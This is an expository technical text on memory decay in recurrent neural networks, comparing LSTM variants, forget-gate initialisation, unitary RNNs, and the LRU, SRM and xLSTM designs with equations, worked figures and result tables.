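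Much of the change in w comes from having only one state component. That component must apply the same gain to the latest input and to the past, and at r = 0.9 it can explain only about two thirds of the target's variance, assuming the target is an exact weighted sum of the inputs. When Fokam and colleagues added a second component, all 100 networks, trained at correlations from 0.7 to 0.9, learned one weight of 0.6 and one of 0. The component with weight 0 passes on the latest input and stores nothing. The other keeps the decay rate the task requires, so correlated inputs change the size and sign of the past's contribution but not how fast it fades. A low recurrent weight in a small network may therefore result from having too few components rather than from a task that needs little history.

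Fokam and colleagues then checked the switching condition on nineteen real series, including exchange-rate volatility, wind speeds, river flow, sunspots and brain recordings. The predicted thresholds ranged from 0.14 for exchange-rate volatility to 0.98 for a brain recording. At 0.98, a positive memory helps only if the target's covariance with the previous input is more than 98% of its covariance with the latest one. In all nineteen series, memory appeared within 0.00015 of the predicted threshold.

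This test is narrow because Fokam and colleagues took only the input correlations from the real series and constructed targets with exactly the demand pattern the theory assumes. They also located each threshold by minimising the loss formula, not by training networks on the series. The agreement shows that the condition, derived for very small w, also identifies the best w overall for these correlations.

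It doesn't do so for six other series with strong cycles or very high persistence, where a distant solution became better before the condition was met. For monthly carbon dioxide levels, the predicted threshold was 0.698, but the best weight jumped from −0.37 to 0.88 at a demand of 0.550. In such data, a slight change in the task can turn a cell that responds to changes into one with a half-life of more than five steps.

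## What slows the decay?

Su and Kuo try to lengthen an LSTM's memory by scaling what the cell writes. Their extended LSTM has a trained vector s for each position in the sequence and multiplies the write at that position by it:

```
cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + sₜ ⊙ iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ
```

The input at step k then contributes

```
(fₜ ⊙ fₜ₋₁ ⊙ … ⊙ fₖ₊₁) ⊙ sₖ ⊙ iₖ ⊙ c̃ₖ
```

to the cell state at step t. One step later this contribution is fₜ₊₁ times as large, whatever the value of sₖ. The factor changes the size of the trace but not the rate at which it decays.

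### A larger trace with the same half-life

With a constant forget gate of 0.95, the half-life is 13.5 steps with or without the factor s. If s = 10, the trace is ten times as large at every lag, so it takes 45 steps longer to fall to any given size.

Su and Kuo point out that for every LSTM there is an extended LSTM with a longer memory, since s can be larger than 1, and that no LSTM has a similar advantage over the extended version. But a slightly higher forget gate value eventually outweighs any fixed s. From lag 220 onwards, an ordinary LSTM with f = 0.96 retains more of a write than an extended LSTM with f = 0.95 and s = 10. Their 2022 survey makes the stronger claim that the extended LSTM "does not suffer from memory decay", which contradicts its own equations.

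The factors can change the balance between early and late inputs. If every sequence has 60 elements and f = 0.95, factors that start at 20.6 and fall by 5% per position, reaching 1 at the end, give all 60 inputs equal weight in the final state. This works only for the sequence length for which the factors were chosen. In a sequence of 1,000 elements, the first factor would have to be about 2 × 10²².

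A separate factor vector for each position would make the model grow with the sequence, so Su and Kuo repeat a fixed number of vectors in a cycle. For 512 units and 512-dimensional inputs, a cycle of 100 adds about 52,000 parameters to the LSTM's 2.1 million. However, repeating the vectors limits how much they can compensate for the decay. With a cycle of three, the inputs at positions 1 and 4 have the same factor, so the input at position 1 is still weakened by three more forget gates than the input at position 4.

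### The test with a single A

The direct evidence for the extended LSTM comes from the test described in the section on the vanishing gradient, in which a one-cell network must indicate whether a string of B's contained an A. Su and Kuo lengthened the strings one element at a time. At lengths of 60 and above, only the extended LSTM's loss still fell to zero.

An LSTM with hand-set weights can solve this task, even with a forget-gate pre-activation of only 3. If the cell writes 1 at an A and nothing at a B, the stored value is still 0.057 after 59 more steps, while a string without an A leaves it at exactly 0. A threshold of 0.03 therefore classifies all 61 strings correctly.

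The training data make this solution hard to find because only one string lacks an A, so the classes become more unbalanced as the strings get longer. If the loss is cross-entropy, a network that ignores its input and always predicts the proportion of strings with an A has a loss of 0.30 at length 10 and 0.08 at length 60. Longer strings therefore increase the lag and also reduce how much the network can lower its loss by solving the task. A balanced training set would separate these two effects.

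Two details also point to training rather than retention. At length 59 the LSTM still kept up, although the A can come 58 steps before the end. At length 60 it responded only weakly to an A at position 30, which is 30 steps before the end. A limit on retention would not erase an A at that lag just because the string had grown by one element.

The factors may still have made training easier. In the plotted example of length 10, they were large at the start of the string and mostly fell towards the end, which is roughly the pattern that offsets decay. A factor above 1 also increases the gradient for the write at its position.

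### Parsing, tagging and predicting words

Su and Kuo also compared the cells on three language tasks. In parsing, the network finds each word's head (the word it depends on grammatically) and names the relation between them. The labelled attachment score (LAS) is the percentage of words for which the network gets both right. In tagging, it assigns each word a part of speech. The attention network in the table has one recurrent network that reads the sentence and a second that produces the output and can access the first one's states directly.

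| Task and network | Vectors in the cycle | LSTM | GRU | Extended LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing, basic network (LAS) | 100 | 25.3 | 29.9 | 36.1 |
| Parsing, attention network (LAS) | 100 | 16.2 | 34.0 | 52.6 |
| Tagging, basic network (% correct) | 1 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 87.4 |
| Tagging, attention network (% correct) | 100 | 31.3 | 34.6 | 81.7 |
| Next word, basic network (perplexity, lower is better) | 3 | 267 | 262 | 249 |

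Position information could instead explain the large parsing gains. The parser must output the position of each word's head, and a different factor at each position indicates the current place in the sentence. An ordinary LSTM has to track this by counting. In the basic tagging network, a single vector scaled all inputs alike, so it could not give older ones more weight, and accuracy barely changed.

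The language models were too small to provide much evidence about practical ones. They had five units and five-dimensional word vectors, so the LSTM cell had 220 parameters and the extended version 240. Their perplexities were far above the roughly 80 that ordinary LSTMs reach on the Penn Treebank.

The much lower perplexities in the same comparison come from networks that process the whole sentence, including the word to be predicted, so these scores don't measure next-word prediction. A bidirectional network, whose backward half starts from the end of the sentence, scored 78.6 with the LSTM and 71.7 with the extended LSTM. The attention network, which processes the whole sentence first, scored 17.9 and 11.4.

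Su and Kuo don't report the forget gate's initial bias, and they don't include an LSTM with a deliberately raised one. That is the obvious comparison, because the bias directly affects the rate of decay.

### Starting the forget gate higher

With small random weights and no bias, a forget gate starts near 0.5, which halves the stored value at every step. Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, warn that this start can make an LSTM look incapable of learning long-range dependencies. Their remedy, which Gers and colleagues had already suggested in 2000, is to start the bias at 1 or 2:

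```
f ≈ σ(b_f):    b_f = 0 → 0.50      b_f = 1 → 0.73      b_f = 2 → 0.88
```

Raising the initial bias of an LSTM's forget gate adds no parameters or computation. After 35 steps, the cell retains about 3 × 10⁻⁹% of a value with a bias of 0, 0.002% with a bias of 1 and 1.2% with a bias of 2.

Jozefowicz and colleagues tested the bias in a search over more than ten thousand recurrent architectures. The arithmetic task was to add or subtract two numbers whose digits were mixed with distracting letters. The XML task was to predict the next character of artificial markup, where each closing tag must repeat the name in its opening tag.

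| Test | LSTM | LSTM with bias 1 | GRU | LSTM without forget gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (% correct) | 89.2 | 90.2 | 89.6 | 29.3 |
| XML (% correct) | 42.5 | 44.4 | 46.0 | 23.4 |
| Nottingham music (error) | 3.49 | 3.42 | 3.41 | 3.73 |
| Penn Treebank (perplexity) | 81.4 | 79.8 | 91.7 | 100.8 |

The paper concludes that the bias "greatly improves" the LSTM and recommends it for every application. The table supports the recommendation better than it supports the claim of a great improvement. Each figure is the best result from many training settings, which can hide a difference in how easily the cells train. The networks trained on windows of only 35 steps, so the tests provide little evidence about long lags.

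Having a forget gate at all matters far more on the arithmetic and XML tasks. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby found that an LSTM with only a forget gate did better than the full LSTM on the five tasks they tried.

### Matching the gates to a range of time scales

A bias of 1 or 2 is still a short memory, with a half-life of 2.2 or 5.5 steps. Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, choose the bias from the lags that the task is expected to contain. If a unit should forget over about T steps, its forget gate should be near 1 − 1/T. Since σ(log(T − 1)) = 1 − 1/T, the bias should be log(T − 1). For tasks with lags up to T_max, they draw a separate bias for each unit:

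```
b_f = log(u),  with u uniform between 1 and T_max − 1
b_i = −b_f
```

They call this chrono initialisation. With T_max = 1,000, the typical bias is 6.2, which gives a half-life of about 350 steps. Because the draw is uniform in u, nine in ten units start with a half-life above 70 steps. Mahto and colleagues' language model, by contrast, had mostly fast-decaying units and a few slow ones.

The rule comes from a question about changes of speed. Suppose someone repeats every element of a sequence ten times. All lags become ten times as long, and a simple RNN generally has no setting of its weights that reproduces its earlier behaviour at the new speed. A leaky RNN does, at least approximately:

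```
hₜ = α·tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b) + (1 − α)·hₜ₋₁
```

Dividing α by ten slows the whole cell tenfold. If the input's speed varies within a sequence, α must vary too, so it becomes a gate computed from the inputs. Tallec and Ollivier thus derive a gate like a GRU's by requiring the network to handle changes of speed.

They tested the argument with networks of 64 units that had to report the previous character of a random string. The task is trivial unless each character repeats many times. Simple RNNs did worse than the other networks at moderate numbers of repeats. Leaky RNNs solved the task perfectly when every character repeated equally often, but not when the number of repeats varied. Gated networks solved both versions.

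Chrono initialisation helped most on artificial tasks with long, known lags. In the copy task, an LSTM with 128 units had to reproduce ten symbols after a delay of 500 or 2,000 steps, and chrono initialisation did clearly better than a forget bias of 1 at both delays. When the delay varied between sequences, the two initialisations did equally well for delays of up to 500 steps, but chrono initialisation did better for delays of up to 1,000. On the addition task with 750 steps, it learned seven times faster.

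The gains on other data were small. For images of digits presented one pixel at a time in scrambled order, the best validation accuracy was 96.3% with chrono initialisation and 95.4% with a bias of 1. There was no clear difference when the pixels were in the usual order. For predicting characters of Wikipedia text, with T_max set to 8, the compression rates were 1.37 and 1.38 respectively (lower is better). Tallec and Ollivier suggest that short-range dependencies dominate in that task.

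The method adds no computation, but it requires an estimate of the longest useful lag. Its input gates also start near 1/T, so a unit with T = 500 initially writes only 0.2% of each candidate. These small writes prevent the drift of an LSTM that keeps and writes at full strength, but each input initially leaves only a small trace, as in a GRU. Unlike a GRU, the LSTM can learn to adjust its forget and input gates independently.

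According to the thesis *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026), Ohno and Kumagai later found that the forget gate still dominates the time scale of an LSTM's hidden state under more general conditions. The thesis itself investigates changing a network's time scales after training, whereas chrono initialisation sets only their initial values.

### Orthogonal and unitary matrices

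A simple RNN has no gates, so slowing its decay means constraining W. In a linear network, an orthogonal W preserves the length of each input's contribution to the state. A unitary matrix does the same for states with complex components.

Ordinary training steps destroy this property, and restoring it by an eigendecomposition takes on the order of N³ operations for N state components. Arjovsky, Shah and Bengio (2015), in *Unitary Evolution Recurrent Neural Networks*, avoid the repair by building W from simple parts that are always unitary:

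```
W = D₃ R₂ F⁻¹ D₂ Π R₁ F D₁
```

Each D rotates every component by its own trained angle, and each R is a trained reflection. Π is a fixed reordering of the components, and F is the Fourier transform, which mixes them all. Every part preserves a vector's length, so W does too. *Kronecker Recurrent Units* (2017) counts 7N parameters for this design, where N is the number of components. For N = 512, that is 3,584 parameters, compared with 262,144 for an unrestricted real matrix. Multiplying a vector by W takes on the order of N log N operations instead of N².

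The activation function can still cause decay. Arjovsky and colleagues use one that adds a trained bias b to the size of each complex component, leaves its angle unchanged, and sets the component to zero if the new size would be negative. The network starts with b = 0, where the function has no effect. Suppose training moves b to −0.001, W only rotates each component separately, and no input arrives. A component of size 1 then loses 0.001 per step and reaches zero after 1,000 steps. This decay is linear and can't be detected from the eigenvalues of W.

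Arjovsky and colleagues prove that the gradient can't explode in a network with an orthogonal W and activation slopes of at most 1. The gradient can still vanish, because the activation max(0, x) has a slope of zero for negative inputs and can erase part of the state at any step.

On the copy task, a unitary network quickly solved delays of 100, 200, 300 and 500 steps, while an LSTM beat a memoryless strategy only at 100. On the addition task, the same two networks performed about equally well at lengths from 100 to 750. The LSTM's copy-task result depends heavily on its set-up. Tallec and Ollivier got better results from an LSTM with a forget bias of 1, which they attribute to the bias, a slightly larger network and longer training. With chrono initialisation, their LSTM also beat the memoryless strategy at a delay of 2,000.

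Must W be exactly orthogonal? Vorontsov, Trabelsi and colleagues (2017), in *On orthogonality and learning recurrent networks with long term dependencies*, let the singular values vary within a margin m around 1:

```
W = P S Qᵀ
sᵢ = 1 + 2m·(σ(pᵢ) − ½)        so that 1 − m < sᵢ < 1 + m
```

P and Q are orthogonal, S is a diagonal matrix of the singular values sᵢ, and training adjusts each pᵢ freely. To keep P orthogonal, they replace the ordinary gradient step with

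```
A = G Pᵀ − P Gᵀ
P_new = (I + ½ηA)⁻¹ (I − ½ηA) P
```

where G is the gradient with respect to P and η the learning rate. The matrix in front of P is always a rotation, so P_new is orthogonal as well. The same rule updates Q. Each update requires solving a system of N equations, which makes this approach much more expensive than the composed unitary matrix.

On the copy task with a linear recurrence, wider margins generally sped up learning at delays of 200 to 1,000 steps. At a delay of 10,000, margins above 0.001 slowed learning, and a network with no limit failed. The effect changes with delay because the growth a margin allows compounds at every step. Over 10,000 steps, a margin of 0.001 allows a contribution to grow at most 22,000-fold, while a margin of 0.01 allows a factor of about 10⁴³.

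Strict orthogonality wasn't always the best choice at shorter lengths either. On the addition task with 1,000 steps and max(0, x) as the activation, neither the strictly orthogonal nor the unrestricted network beat a constant answer within 2,000 epochs. The copy task became much harder with tanh in the recurrence. Even a delay of 100 steps needed thousands of epochs and a penalty that pulled W towards orthogonality.

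The constraint also has drawbacks that don't depend on how one enforces it. Tallec and Ollivier note that an orthogonal matrix makes it hard to forget useless information, and *Kronecker Recurrent Units* lists retained noise among the problems of the unitary network. Kerg and colleagues add that unitary matrices are a small subset of the matrices whose eigenvalues all have size 1. The constraint excludes, for example, the stretched rotations that Lee studied, which also hold inputs indefinitely.

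### Decay as an explicit parameter

Several newer designs drop the full recurrent matrix and give each state component its own decay factor. In the linear recurrent unit (LRU), which Zucchet and Orvieto found easier to train than a fully connected linear network, the factor is a complex number λ:

```
hₜ = λ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + √(1 − |λ|²) ⊙ (U xₜ)
|λ| = exp(−exp(ν))
```

*Streaming Recurrent Memory* (Elsayed, Pham and Mahmood, 2026) explains that the size of λ sets how fast a component decays, and its angle sets how fast it oscillates. Writing |λ| as the double exponential exp(−e^ν) keeps it between 0 and 1 for any trained value of ν and gives a half-life of ln 2 · e^(−ν) steps. Lowering ν from −6 to −7 lengthens the half-life from about 280 to 760 steps.

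The square root stops the state from growing as the memory gets longer. For independent inputs, it cancels the factor 1/(1 − w²) in the variance of a linear cell. It also makes slow components take in less of each input, as Lim and Yoon point out, though the effect is milder than in a GRU.

| Cell | Factor on the old state | Largest factor on new content when the old state keeps 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
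| GRU | z | 0.001 |
| LRU | λ | 0.045 |
| LSTM | f | 1 |
| Streaming Recurrent Memory | exp(−exp(a)) | 1 |

Streaming Recurrent Memory (SRM), the design that Elsayed and colleagues propose, uses the same double exponential but lets the current input set the decay. Its memory is a matrix H that stores values v under keys k:

```
Hₜ = diag(exp(−exp(aₜ))) Hₜ₋₁ + kₜ vₜᵀ
aₜ = W_a xₜ + b_a
```

Each row of H has its own decay factor. W_a starts at zero, and the initial biases spread the rows over a range of time scales, much as in chrono initialisation. SRM is designed to learn from a stream without storing it, so the error propagates back only one step and can't train earlier writes to the memory. SRM therefore uses fixed random projections for its keys and values and learns how to read the memory and how fast each row decays.

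Tests of SRM show that slow decay alone doesn't make a memory useful. In one test, an agent saw several symbols, each paired with "left" or "right", and after a delay had to turn in the direction paired with one of them. SRM succeeded more than 99% of the time with two, four or eight pairs. A network with fixed complex decay factors, like the LRU's, solved the version with one pair but reached only 84%, 67% and 63% with two, four and eight. Elsayed and colleagues attribute the gap to SRM storing each direction under a key that identifies its symbol.

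Another experiment added near-perfect reflections to SRM's memory update. These hardly weaken the stored content, because a reflection preserves length, but they move the stored keys away from the queries that would have retrieved them. In untrained networks, retrieval accuracy after 64 further inputs was about 30%, compared with 90% without the reflections. A readout trained for a fixed lag could undo a fixed rotation, but these reflections depended on the inputs.

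SRM's capacity is limited because interference grows with the number of stored items and the network can't learn what to erase. The experiments were also small, with language models of about 13 million parameters.

The xLSTM slows forgetting differently. Lim and Yoon describe it as an LSTM with exponential gates and an additional normalisation state. In its scalar form, the core is

```
cₜ = fₜ·cₜ₋₁ + iₜ·c̃ₜ
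nₜ = fₜ·nₜ₋₁ + iₜ
output ∝ cₜ / nₜ
```

An exponential input gate has no upper limit, and dividing c by n turns the output into a weighted average of past candidates. If nothing new is written, c and n shrink by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. Suppose f = 0.9, one input has an input gate of 1, and all later inputs have an input gate of e⁻¹⁰ and a candidate of 0. The stored value in c halves every 6.6 steps, but the ratio takes about 73 steps to halve. But a single later input with a gate of e⁵ reduces the old value's share of the average to below 1%, even if the forget gate stays open.

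Slow decay does not require exponential gates. In Lim and Yoon's artificial tasks with 2,048 elements, the xLSTM, which has exponential gates, scored 100% on recalling a fact and 73% on reporting the latest of several values. Their own model, Naju, uses ordinary sigmoid gates and did almost as well on the first task and better on the second.

### Where the linear analysis is exact

The linear analysis is exact for a single LRU layer. After n steps, an input's contribution to the state is λⁿ times its initial contribution, whatever the other inputs are. An orthogonal or unitary network has this property only if its recurrence is linear, as in the copy experiments of Vorontsov and colleagues.

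In SRM the decay factors depend on the input but not on the memory, so their product is the exact derivative of the present memory with respect to an earlier one. An input's full effect also includes how it changes the amount of older content that stays. The same holds for c and n in an xLSTM whose gates depend only on the input, although the output is a ratio and so isn't linear in them. When gates depend on the previous output, as in an ordinary LSTM or the extended LSTM, earlier memory also affects later memory indirectly through the gates.

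Stacking layers weakens these guarantees. The functions between layers are usually nonlinear, and the gates of an upper layer take as input the output of the layer below, which already contains information about earlier inputs. In the language models of Elsayed and colleagues, which stack four recurrent blocks, the decay in the upper blocks therefore depends on earlier text as well as the current character.
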